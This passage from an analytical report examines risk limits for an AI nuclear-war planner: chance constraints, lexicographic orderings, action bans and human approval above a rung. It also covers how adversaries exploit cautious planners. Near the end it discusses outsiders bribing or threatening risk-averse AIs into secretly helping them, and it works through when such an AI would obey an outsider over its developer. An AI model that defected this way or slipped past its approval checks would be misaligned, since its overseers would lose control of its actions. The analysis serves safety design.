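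In a test on a simulated power grid with 14 junctions and a battery, the probability of too much overloading had to stay below 15%. With 1,500 samples for each pairing of situation and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy every time. A rival method that limited the expected overload returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With perfect knowledge of the grid, the rival's best policy earned only about 0.2% less, so the method's main advantage was that it needed less data. The 15% limit is far looser than anyone would accept for the probability of nuclear war.

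A second version of the method trains a policy directly from simulated runs, then tests it on fresh ones. If the policy fails the test, the method returns UNRESOLVED. Testing one constraint takes 2 ln(2/ζ)/ρ² runs, where ζ is the accepted chance of error and ρ is the gap between the policy's risk and the limit. With ζ at 5%, guaranteeing that HOLD's 0.1% risk passes a limit of 0.2% (ρ = 0.001) would take about 7.4 million runs. Tests designed for rare events need far fewer runs, but still thousands.

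Neither version prevents stochastic self-destruction, because Lu and Yi's limit applies only to the risk measured from the start. The policy of escalating whenever the planner is losing has a true risk of 1% from the start, so the method could certify it given a 2% limit and enough data. Because the table contains a separate bound for every situation, a developer could also require the bound to stay within the limit wherever the planner still has a choice. The planner would then hold at the losing position, but it would again have a reason to avoid bad news.

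## Lexicographic escalation limits: some actions ruled out first

A lexicographic ordering ranks options by the highest-priority aim first and uses a lower-priority aim only to choose among options that do equally well on the higher one. Dictionaries order words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. For a planner that may escalate when losing, the top priority could be to minimize the probability of catastrophe, to keep that probability close to its minimum, or to avoid a list of forbidden actions.

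If the planner's first aim is to minimize the probability of catastrophe, it concedes, because CONCEDE has no risk of catastrophe and HOLD has 0.1%. It would also concede if HOLD's risk were one in a billion, or if the adversary demanded unconditional surrender. The second aim matters only when the probabilities tie exactly, which estimates almost never do. In a real war, where every option carries some risk, the planner would choose based on differences in estimated risk much smaller than its forecast errors.

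*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example of the same rigidity. An agent can earn a reward of 10 with no expected rule violations, 15 with a violation score of 0.2, or 20 with a violation score of 1. Under strict ordering, the agent picks the 10. The proposed fix is a tolerance margin, often called slack. With a slack of 0.5 the agent picks the 15, and with a slack of 1.5 it picks the 20.

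In the worked case, a slack of 1 percentage point allows any option whose risk is within 1 point of the lowest available. At the losing position, this allows HOLD and rules out ESCALATE. Because the lowest available risk is zero, the rule behaves like a 1% chance constraint, and it fails in the same way at the start of the war.

| First priority | Second priority | Choice at the losing position | Plan made at the start |
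|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk of catastrophe | Any | CONCEDE | CONCEDE |
| Within 1 point of the lowest risk | Chance of victory | HOLD | ESCALATE |
| Within 1 point of the lowest risk | Expected score | HOLD | HOLD |
| No forbidden actions | Chance of victory or expected score | HOLD | HOLD |

Slack differs from a fixed limit when every option is dangerous. Suppose again that the adversary withdraws its terms and HOLD's risk rises to 2%. No option meets a 1% limit, but a planner allowed 1 point of slack above the lowest available risk may accept up to 3%, so it holds. However, the permitted risk rises with that lowest risk. If HOLD's risk reached 9.5%, ESCALATE's 10% would be within the slack, and a planner whose second aim was victory would escalate.

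Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast slack with a threshold. For example, slack might allow a trip to take up to 20% longer than the fastest route, while a threshold might require arrival within 30 minutes. All options that meet the threshold count as equal, and if none does, the one that comes closest ranks highest. Applied to the risk of catastrophe, a threshold amounts to a chance constraint with the lowest-risk option as the fallback.

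### Giving up continuity

Expected utility theory assumes that preferences cover every pair of options, don't run in circles, and satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that if A is better than B, a 10% chance of A is better than a 10% chance of B, provided the other 90% of cases are the same either way. Continuity means that a break-even gamble always exists, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other assumptions still allow expected utility, but each outcome may need a list of numbers instead of one. The decision-maker compares the lists in order, using later numbers only to break ties.

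*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a simple condition under which two numbers are enough to rank options. Under its Safety First axiom, any option with some chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every option with none. The first number is minus the probability of catastrophe, and the second is the expected score with catastrophe counted as zero. CONCEDE gets (0, 10), HOLD gets (−0.001, 40) and ESCALATE gets (−0.1, 15).

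Shakerinava and colleagues also extend the theory to sequences of decisions, proving that some fixed policy, with no randomisation, is best from every starting situation. A chance-constrained planner's best policy may need to randomise and may depend on where the planner started. They trace the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic orderings satisfy and chance constraints violate. Adding the 90% of campaigns that go well can make a gamble satisfy a chance constraint, but it doesn't change how a lexicographic ordering ranks that gamble against the alternatives.

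Strictly, the proof requires every aim to discount the future, but a probability of catastrophe counts a disaster in month 12 the same as one in month 1. If the campaign has a fixed last move, a planner can get the same guarantee by working backwards from it, though its choices may then depend on the date.

The result is of limited use because it covers only the strict ordering, under which the planner surrenders. Allowing slack in the ordering violates the independence axiom, as a chance constraint does. Banning actions doesn't require the theorem, because it leaves an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions, and an expected-score planner already has a fixed best policy there.

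Shakerinava and colleagues add that lexicographic aims suit only cases where no gain on the lower aim could make up for a loss on the higher one, and that such cases may be uncommon. Even avoiding nuclear war may not qualify, because a government that keeps fighting a nuclear power has accepted some risk of nuclear war in return for something else.

### Imitating an order with weights

A designer can sometimes get the effect of an ordering from a single score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI assistant five aims: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to wait for approval.

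This works because the planner either waits or doesn't. Outcome scores in the worked case run from −1000 to 100, so a penalty of more than 1,100 points for taking a forbidden action guarantees that the planner never prefers one while a permitted action remains. No finite penalty on the probability of catastrophe can guarantee that the planner always prefers the less risky option, because two options can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount. Increasing that penalty is equivalent to lowering the score for catastrophe, which has the difficulties described earlier.

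Nayebi proves that if the assistant has to learn its aims from data, its chance of failing is at most a constant times the combined errors in learning and planning. The constant grows as the gaps between the weights shrink.

### Learning ordered aims

In a large problem, the planner has to learn which actions satisfy the first aim. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that provably converge to a correct ordering. One algorithm stores a separate table of estimated values for each aim. In each situation, it finds the actions within a small tolerance of the best on the first aim, then picks the one that does best on the second.

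The proof requires the tolerance to be smaller than the gap between any two actions' values. In the worked case, CONCEDE and HOLD differ in risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so the proof covers only tolerances below 0.1 points, at which the planner concedes. A weaker result holds for larger tolerances. The total loss on the first aim is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance at each decision and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 points could accumulate to a loss of 10 points, which equals all of ESCALATE's risk.

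The agent must also try every action in every situation an unlimited number of times. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning, so a planner would have to try nuclear escalation only in a simulator.

Thresholds also break the Bellman equation, which value-based learning relies on. The equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. It fails under a thresholded ordering because whether a continuation is acceptable can depend on what the agent has already gained or lost.

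Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate a related failure in a small maze. The agent's first aim is to reach a goal, the only place that gives a reward, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. With discounting, only the final step into the goal has enough value to meet the threshold, so everywhere else the agent pursues only the goal and walks across the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so nothing ever makes it go there.

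The alternative method adjusts the policy directly. At each training step, the program finds the change that most improves the first unmet aim, then alters that change to avoid harming any more important aim. In a maze where the first aim was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the first aim was to reach the goal, 4 of 10 did. This improves on the older method, which failed on this problem, but a developer still couldn't rely on it to prevent a nuclear strike.

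Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to an action ban. In each situation, their program assigns a value of minus infinity to every action that isn't nearly optimal for the higher-priority aim. Because the test applies separately in every situation, safe outcomes elsewhere can't offset the danger of ESCALATE at the losing position, much as with a chance constraint that holds after every history. But the ban depends on the program's learned estimates, so a planner that underestimated the danger of escalating would permit escalation.

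A planner could instead learn from records, without acting. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy to minimise safety costs on recorded data, then retrains it for reward, with a penalty that grows when costs exceed a budget. Despite the method's name, the second stage is closer to a constraint than to a strict ordering. The bound on excess cost shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes four times as many records. The bound also assumes that the records cover everything the policy might do, so without records of nuclear exchanges it guarantees nothing for the actions that matter most.

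### Banning named actions

A ban that people write by hand needs no estimate of the probability of nuclear war. With ESCALATE removed, the planner chooses HOLD over CONCEDE whether it maximizes expected score or the chance of victory. It makes the same choice at the start of the war, so the ban is time consistent. The ban also doesn't make the planner more passive, since an expected-score planner still holds until HOLD's risk reaches 3%. The ban covers violence that is certain to succeed, such as the launch in Touchent's game. An adversary might operate just under a known ban, but that is a separate problem.

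*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), drawing on work by Krasowski and colleagues, lists three ways to enforce a ban while a policy keeps learning. Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Replacement swaps a forbidden choice for a safe one, and projection changes it to a permitted action, typically the nearest. Projection works poorly on an escalation ladder because the nearest permitted action to a nuclear strike is the most severe act short of one.

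Designers must still decide where the ban begins. Accidents in Payne's games could raise an action by as many as three rungs, so a ban there would have to start three rungs below any nuclear rung it was meant to prevent. Each rung the designers add to the ban also removes a threat or signal that might have ended the crisis peacefully.

A ban is harder to define when actions don't come from a menu, as in League and Dawson's game, because nobody can list every dangerous move in advance. A conventional raid might destroy nuclear missiles that the planner didn't know were there. A cyberattack on early-warning radar uses no nuclear weapons, but the adversary might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. If the ban is written in words and a language model interprets it, the same model that proposes an action also decides whether the ban applies, unless a separate system checks.

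Permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the planner may order conventional raids, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. After 20 raids the total risk is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, nearly the same as ESCALATE's, even though the planner has never broken the ban. Designers could cap the number of raids or limit the accumulated risk, but a risk limit would require the risk estimates that the ban was supposed to avoid.

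The second aim, expected score, therefore still matters, as it does under a chance constraint. If that score is sensible, HOLD scores higher than most of the gambles the ban permits, and the ban is a safeguard for cases where the scores or forecasts are wrong.

### Military rules that resemble escalation limits

Armed forces already use rules of this kind. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires each regional command to keep a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as medical, religious and cultural sites. For other targets, analysts estimate collateral damage at up to five levels. If the estimate at one level is low, the attack may go ahead under that level's restrictions on weapons and fuses; otherwise, analysts move to the next level, where the restrictions are usually tighter.

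The first three levels require that an unprotected person outside the hazard area have less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. The fourth requires less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings, and the fifth estimates casualties. The true risk can exceed these cut-offs even when the estimate meets them, because the method leaves out weapon malfunctions, unexpected passers-by and secondary explosions. It also doesn't apply to nuclear weapons.

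The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) has a neater rule for protecting friendly troops. Specialists work out in advance the distance at which a weapon has a 0.1% chance of incapacitating a soldier. Any attack inside that distance is "danger close", and may go ahead only if the ground commander accepts the risk by passing their initials to the aircraft. This turns a limit on probability into a limit on distance, which people can check during a battle. Some accuracy is lost, since terrain, buildings and the angle of attack can raise or lower the real risk considerably. A planner's designers could similarly study the risks of different actions before a war and convert the results into a list of forbidden rungs.

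Few of these rules are absolute. Under the same manual, officers ask whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether they must pass the decision to the next level of command. The legal test for excessive harm, proportionality, compares civilian harm with military advantage. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* calls this judgment highly subjective because it compares unlike things that are hard to measure, and notes that guidance from higher command puts the rules into practice.

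Self-defence is a standing exception. Lawfare explains that strikes in self-defence face notably fewer restrictions than offensive ones. This makes sense for human soldiers under fire, but copying the exception into a planner's escalation limit could undo the limit, because a losing side is under attack nearly all the time. The exception would then apply in just the situations where the planner is most likely to choose a long shot.

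Governments also loosen such limits under pressure. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports that the Pentagon let the commander of that war approve strikes that could kill civilians, including riskier ones that had previously needed Central Command's approval. Targets had escaped while commanders waited for that approval. Officials also described a sliding scale of acceptable civilian casualties based on the target's value and location. The US military had used numerical casualty cut-offs in Iraq and Syria, and Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018. A government that gave a planner an escalation limit could loosen it in the same way, and would feel the most pressure to do so when it was losing.

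### Asking a human above a certain rung

Designers can let a person lift the limit. The planner then acts alone below a chosen rung but has to ask above it. At the losing position it could recommend ESCALATE, but it would hold until someone approved.

The most important setting is therefore what the planner does while it waits for an answer. If it treats silence as a refusal, a slow or broken connection leaves it at HOLD, which is the better choice anyway. If it treats ten minutes of silence as consent, the limit disappears whenever the person in charge is asleep or the adversary jams the network. Defaulting to no is a disadvantage only when waiting is dangerous, for example when an attack seems to be on its way, and those are also the cases in which a false alarm would do the most harm.

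The person has to be able to refuse for good reasons. To prove that the assistant benefits people on average, Nayebi assumes, among other things, that the overseer stops it whenever its action is worse in expectation than stopping. An overseer with a few minutes and no independent forecast can't do that reliably. Nayebi's truthfulness aim only partly helps, because it rewards the assistant if every sentence it utters is true. A planner could truthfully report that escalation triples the chance of victory and leave out the 10% risk of catastrophe. The request should therefore follow a fixed form that states the risk of catastrophe and the best permitted alternative.

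Repeated requests can weaken the limit. If the planner asks once a day for 30 days and each request has an independent 5% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A refusal should stand until the facts change, and someone other than the planner should judge whether they have.

Governments may try to save time by approving escalation in advance. A plan to escalate if losing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe when judged before the war, but a 10% risk when judged from the losing position. Governments should therefore base advance approval on the risk in the situation where the planner would act on it.

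Even a well-informed human may not restrain escalation. The person who can approve a nuclear strike is likely to be the head of government, who may also be gambling for resurrection and could cite the planner's recommendation. Requiring a second approval from someone whose position doesn't depend on the war would help, but would slow the decision.

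## How an adversary can exploit a cautious planner

An adversary can extract concessions from a cautious planner by making resistance slightly more dangerous. Suppose the planner has secured a settlement worth 50, and the adversary demands that it accept terms worth 10 instead. If the planner refuses, catastrophe follows with probability r, and otherwise it keeps the 50. A planner that maximizes expected score values refusing at 50 − 1050r, so it yields once r exceeds 40/1050, or 3.8%. The table gives the smallest r that makes each planner yield, and the worst terms each would accept to remove a risk of 0.5%.

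| Objective | Yields 40 points when r reaches | Worst terms accepted to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | Never | Pays nothing |
| Expected score | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Square-root utility | 1.9% | 39.5 |
| Chance constraint, δ = 1% | Just over 1% | 49.8 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.004 | 0.26% | −21 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.19% | −55 |
| Strict lexicographic | Anything above 0 | Any terms |

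The success-probability planner never yields as long as resisting leaves it some chance of victory. The chance-constrained planner here maximises expected score within its limit and counts catastrophe as 0. A negative number in the last column means the planner would accept total defeat. The CVaR planner yields at α times the level of danger at which the expected-score planner yields, so at an α of 0.05 the adversary needs to create only a twentieth as much danger.

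The chance-constrained planner gives up almost nothing until the risk exceeds its limit, and then it gives up everything. An adversary that can raise the risk to 1.01% can therefore obtain unconditional surrender. An expected-score planner would give up at most 10.6 points under the same threat. A ban on escalation doesn't change these results, because yielding isn't escalation. An expected-score planner with a ban still yields at a risk of 3.8%.

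### Repeated threats

The adversary can also renew its threat after each concession. If it can create only a 1% risk, its first threat gets 10.5 points from an expected-score planner, leaving the planner with 39.5. Further threats reduce this to 29.1, then 18.8, then 8.6, and the fifth makes the planner accept total defeat. Because the planner yields every time, the adversary never runs the risk it threatens.

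The planner loses everything this way only if it treats each threat as the last. Suppose it foresees that yielding will eventually leave it with 0, and that a single refusal would stop the threats. Refusing a 1% threat is then worth 39.5 and yielding is worth 0, so it refuses. Foresight helps the more cautious planners much less. It raises the threat probability at which the entropic planner yields from 0.26% to 0.34%, and the CVaR planner's from 0.19% to 0.24%, so both still yield to a 1% threat.

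A refusal may not stop the threats, either. A planner that refuses ten threats, each carrying a 1% risk, runs a total risk of 9.6%, nearly as much as ESCALATE's. If the planner has a 1% limit on accumulated risk, the adversary can use it up with smaller threats. Three refusals at 0.3% each use 0.9 points, so the planner has to surrender to a fourth such threat. Other states may also be watching. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists a large potential loss among the conditions that favour extortion, and adds that signalling effects on others can matter beyond the single threat.

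### Brinkmanship when resolve is known

A threat to deliberately launch an all-out nuclear attack is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the state that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling's alternative was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control. Both sides bear that risk, and each decides how long to go on bearing it.

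Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the maximum risk of a nuclear strike it will run to prevail. A state has more resolve when it values prevailing more or would lose more by backing down, and less when the feared catastrophe is worse. The yielding points in the table therefore measure a planner's resolve, and anyone who knows the planner's objective and scores can calculate them.

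Powell shows that if both sides know who is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute side backs down at the outset because it knows the other side would always escalate further. Publishing a cautious planner's objective could therefore make nuclear war less likely, but the planner's own side would have to make concessions.

The adversary must also be willing to take the risk it threatens. If it would gain 40 points and lose 1000 in a catastrophe, it will accept a risk of up to about 3.8%, so it is evenly matched with an expected-score planner. An adversary that would gain only 2 points will accept a 0.2% risk, which is just enough against the CVaR planner. Extreme caution therefore exposes a state to threats from adversaries that have little to gain.

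The planner acts on its estimate of r, which the adversary can influence. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or seem irrational. An adversary would have to work hard to persuade a planner that the risk is 4%, but an erratic speech or some faked signals from a missile base might be enough to persuade it that the risk is 0.2%.

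### Striking first out of caution

Making a planner more averse to catastrophe can also make it attack. Suppose no concession is available and the planner estimates that the adversary may be about to launch. Waiting carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and otherwise preserves the settlement worth 50. Striking first carries a 1% risk and otherwise leaves a ruined country with a score of 0.

| Objective | Value of waiting | Value of striking | Choice | Strikes if the risk of waiting exceeds |
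|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 29 | −10 | Wait | 5.7% |
| Square-root utility | 31.76 | 31.31 | Wait | 3.4% |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.004 | −159.7 | −107.3 | Strike | 1.3% |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −370 | −200 | Strike | 1.2% |
| Chance constraint, δ = 1% | Over the limit | Within the limit | Strike | 1% |
| Strict lexicographic | 2% risk | 1% risk | Strike | 1% |
| Ban on striking, then expected score | 29 | Forbidden | Wait | Never |

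The planners that strike are the ones that give in most easily to threats. They value halving the risk of catastrophe more than everything a settlement would preserve. The entropic planner is especially worrying because, with the same θ of 0.004, it chose HOLD at the losing position, so a developer who tested only that position would have approved it. It waits here only if θ is below about 0.0025, and the CVaR planner waits only if α is above 0.22. A lexicographic planner with 1 percentage point of slack and expected score as its second aim waits by a narrow margin and would strike if the risk of waiting were 2.1%.

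Only the ban forbids the strike outright. The drawback is that the planner would wait even if an attack were nearly certain and a first strike could stop most of it. That may be acceptable, given how unreliable such forecasts are.

Two cautious planners facing each other are more dangerous than one. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a small initial chance of attack can grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears the other's fear. Suppose two planners with 1% risk limits each put the risk of an accident at 0.8% and the chance that the other will panic and strike at 0.3%. Waiting then carries a 1.1% risk, which exceeds the limit, so each prefers to strike. If each knows the other's objective, each can work out that the other prefers to strike, and the estimated chance of a strike rises from 0.3% to near-certainty. Two expected-score planners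 with the same initial estimates would both wait, because 1.1% is far below their 5.7% threshold for striking.

This also limits how far an adversary can safely threaten a cautious planner. If the adversary puts its missiles on alert while offering terms, the planner makes a concession, but if it offers no terms, the planner may attack. A third country that wanted a war between the two countries could fake such an alert.

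### When risk aversion weakens a bargainer

Economists have studied a milder version of the problem, in which two sides divide something valuable and get nothing if they fail to agree. John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the two sides' utility gains. Two risk-neutral bargainers dividing 100 points would get 50 each. If one of them instead has square-root utility and receives x points, the product is √x × (100 − x), which is largest when x is about 33.3. The risk-averse side gets only a third because a larger share adds too little utility to justify risking a breakdown.

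Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, in general, a more risk-averse bargainer does worse than a less risk-averse one against the same opponent. This holds under both Nash's solution and a rival solution that gives each side the same fraction of its best possible utility. In the example, the rival solution gives the risk-averse side 38.2 points.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that this result is fragile. They construct bargainers who are tougher than a benchmark bargainer against every opponent, even though they are more averse to every risk except those involving breakdown or comparably bad outcomes. Under Nash's solution, aversion to risks over bad outcomes is what weakens a bargainer.

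The aversion to bad outcomes that an adversary can exploit also stops a planner from gambling on a long shot. If a bargainer regards any share below 30 as no better than a breakdown, and is risk-neutral above that, Nash's bargaining solution gives it 65 points. It does better because it is willing to gamble when it expects a poor deal, as leaders do when they gamble for resurrection. Designers can't expect to remove that willingness from a planner and keep all the bargaining power that came with it.

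Risk aversion can help when the agreement itself is dangerous. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) consider agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse player must then get better terms to compensate for the risk. Suppose a frozen front gives the planner a safe 10 points, and the adversary offers a peace treaty that requires the planner to dismantle its early-warning radars, adding a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. An expected-score planner signs if the treaty is otherwise worth at least 15.1 points. The entropic planner requires 92.3 points, and the CVaR planner requires 122, which is more than victory is worth. This caution helps protect the planner from being cheated, but it also rules out a treaty that both sides might reasonably want.

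Uncertainty about the other side can also change the result. Osborne finds that in wars of attrition where neither side knows everything about the other, making one side more risk-averse can hurt its opponent. A side may even want to appear more risk-averse than it is. So the adversary doesn't always benefit from a planner's caution, but it usually does when the planner's objective is public and the adversary controls the danger.

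### Operating below a known limit

An adversary that knows which acts would trigger a strong response can stay just short of them. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state trying to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent needs a conventional option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. Publishing a planner's escalation limit makes such options easier to find, because the adversary then knows which replies the planner has ruled out.

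The obvious method is to seize territory in small pieces. Suppose retaking a village adds a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, which lowers the expected score by about 3 points. A planner that maximizes expected score will let the adversary keep any village worth less than that. The adversary can then take 20 villages worth 2 points each and gain 40 points, because retaking any one of them would lower the planner's expected score.

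The Korean War is the best-known historical case of an enemy using such a limit for protection. Chinese and Soviet pilots flew from airfields in Manchuria, which the US government would not let its pilots bomb. The communist side also largely left American bases in Japan alone, so a known limit can protect both sides if each expects the other to keep to it. GPT-5.2 did not benefit this way in Payne's open-ended games, where its opponents responded to its restraint with more pressure.

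Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, models a state that can use more force only by accepting more nuclear risk. When risk rises more sharply with force, very violent conflict becomes less likely and lower-level conflict more likely. A challenger also uses less force when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. A defender that hands its decisions to a planner known for caution should therefore expect challengers to use more force.

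Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, shows how the danger of escalation can undermine a defender. In the model, a conventional war ends faster when the sides are unequal, which leaves less time for accidents. If p is the defender's chance of winning conventionally, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + a/(p(1 − p))),

where n sets how accident-prone the situation is and a sets how fast wars end by conventional means. If n is 4% of a, the chance is 0.99% in an even war and 0.36% when one side is a nine-to-one favourite. A planner with a 0.5% limit would then defend itself as an overwhelming favourite or a hopeless underdog, but not when the sides were equal.

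Schram finds that when deterrence depends on the defender's willingness to fight, nuclear risk can force the defender to buy more conventional weapons than it would need if nuclear weapons didn't exist. A long conflict also carries nuclear dangers, which gives states a reason to win quickly. Schram suggests that the Soviet Union may have crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively for this reason. An adversary facing a cautious planner has a similar reason to seize what it wants quickly and leave the planner to decide whether to risk taking it back.

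### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to apply the limit only to the risk that the planner itself adds. Resisting a threat then uses none of the allowance, because the danger comes from the adversary. The rule needs careful wording, because excluding every catastrophe that the adversary chose to cause would also exclude the retaliation that makes ESCALATE dangerous.

A better version counts every catastrophe that results from the planner changing course, including those caused by retaliation, and gives no credit for catastrophes avoided. The planner then chooses the option within the limit that has the highest expected score, and that score still includes every source of danger. With a 1% limit, the planner rejects ESCALATE, resists threats up to 3.8% and waits in the first-strike case. It would still strike if the risk of waiting passed 5.7%, so designers would need to add a ban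 to rule that out.

The drawback is that someone has to define the present course. If an adversary seizes territory overnight, its occupation becomes the new baseline, and any attempt to retake the land counts against the planner's limit. The baseline can also rise gradually, because each step the planner takes within the limit becomes the starting point for the next.

The designers could instead commit the planner in advance to a proportionate reply, such as withdrawing an offer or imposing new sanctions, whenever the adversary raises the risk. Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 20% chance that the planner will give in anyway and hand over 40 points. The expected gain from the threat is then 8 points, so the reply deters the adversary only if it takes away more than 10 points in the other 80% of cases.

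The planner must be unable to cancel this commitment. Suppose that without it, the planner always surrenders to the adversary and is left with 10. With it, the adversary still threatens the planner one time in ten, and resisting each threat carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Before any threat, the CVaR planner values the commitment at 29, so it accepts. Once a threat arrives, it values resistance at −160 and surrender at 10, so it would cancel the commitment if it could.

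Automatic replies are dangerous when the provocation was an accident, as some were in Payne's games, because a planner with a fixed reply would retaliate anyway. If each reply is slightly milder than the act it answers, an exchange between two such planners can at least die down. The adversary can also commit first, and if both sides have made irrevocable commitments, they cannot avoid a conflict.

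Secrecy makes the planner harder to anticipate. Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, explains that randomising in a game of pure conflict keeps the opponent from deducing what a player will do. Suppose the planner's limit is sometimes 1% and sometimes 5%, and the adversary can't credibly threaten more than 3.8%. If the two limits are equally likely, an adversary that threatens just over 1% gains 40 points half the time and loses about 10 points in expected damage the other half. The threat is still worth making, and it now carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, whereas with a known limit the planner would have surrendered. To deter the adversary, the planner would have to use the 5% limit about 80% of the time.

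That fits Powell's finding that uncertainty about resolve produces crises. Secrecy is also hard to keep. If the planner runs on a commercial language model, the adversary can buy access to the same model and test it thousands of times. The random draw therefore has to happen outside the model, shortly before the planner needs it. Secrecy also prevents allies and legislatures from checking the limit.

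A ban on striking first can be public while the amount of pressure the planner will tolerate stays secret. The public ban reassures the adversary and weakens the reciprocal fear of attack. The adversary still learns something from the ban, but much less than it would from a published yielding point.

Finally, a government could require human approval for concessions as well as for escalation. The adversary would then have to guess a person's resolve instead of calculating the planner's, and couldn't extract concessions at machine speed. The approval rule should apply to the total conceded, because the adversary could otherwise ask for 40 points in amounts too small to need approval. If the danger is real, the planner continues to bear the risk while it waits for approval. The adversary can also threaten the official who decides.

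### Bribes and threats against AIs that work for pay

A related weakness is that if modest payments are enough to keep a risk-averse AI loyal, an outsider might buy its loyalty. Thornley and MacAskill discuss this in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* and answer that such an AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. For example, an AI that thinks its developer is 51% likely to keep a promise of $394 will turn down an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thinks the outsider is no more than 50% likely to deliver. They expect developers to be more credible than outsiders, because a developer can build a record of paying, while an outsider's offer may be a test or a trick.

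The same calculation favors the outsider if the AI finds the outsider slightly more credible than the developer. If the AI thinks the outsider's promise has a 52% chance of being kept, an offer of about $326 beats the developer's $394. An offer of about $396 beats any offer from the developer, because the AI's utility from the developer can never exceed 0.51. The scheme therefore depends almost entirely on the developer's reputation, which could be fragile in a war that might remove the government making the promise.

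Threats are a harder problem than bribes. Critics of the proposal imagine a foreign power telling the AI that it will lose everything in a strike on its data centres unless it secretly helps. Defenders reply that the developer can make a similar threat more credibly, because it watches the AI closely, can stop the AI's pay at any time and has a record of doing what it says. They add that the foreign power may not notice whether the AI obeyed, may fail to carry out the strike, or may turn out to be the developer running a test.

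The critics then suppose that the foreign power threatens something that the AI considers far worse than having nothing. The defenders' answer depends on the idea that the AI can use its pay to mitigate a catastrophe. It then tries to minimise the chance that a catastrophe happens and mitigation fails. It gives in only if

P(threat carried out if it resists) / P(threat carried out if it yields) > P(mitigation fails if it yields) / P(mitigation fails if it resists).

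Suppose the foreign power carries out its threat 2% of the time if the AI resists and 0.5% of the time if it yields, a ratio of 4. Suppose also that mitigation fails 90% of the time for an AI that has lost its pay and 10% of the time for one that has kept it, a ratio of 9. The AI resists because the second ratio is larger. Defenders add that the developer can raise the second ratio by paying extra to any AI that reports a threat.

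The critics' best reply is that some catastrophes can't be mitigated. The ratio on the right is then about 1, and the AI yields even if the threatened catastrophe is very unlikely, provided resisting makes it more likely. This objection is especially strong for a military planner, because no salary can undo a nuclear exchange. Such a planner would behave like the strict lexicographic one and yield whenever r is above zero. Frequent fake threats would help only if the planner couldn't tell them from real ones, and even then it might decide that yielding was safer.

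Mitigation, where possible, can weaken the AI's restraint. Thornley and MacAskill note that if the AI is more than 90% sure of receiving and spending its pay in worlds where catastrophe occurs, it will obey instructions that multiply the risk by about 10. Moving from HOLD to ESCALATE multiplies the risk by 100, so by the same reasoning an AI that was more than 99% sure of receiving and spending its pay in those worlds would obey an order to escalate.

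## Training a risk attitude into a language model

A search-based planner applies its risk formula in every position, winning or losing. But a language model has to get its attitude to risk from a prompt or from training, and either may fail in a losing position that nobody tested.

Prompting seems to be a weaker way to give a model a risk attitude than further training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that models given a target utility function only in their prompt largely failed to follow it on new questions, while further training shifted their choices towards it.

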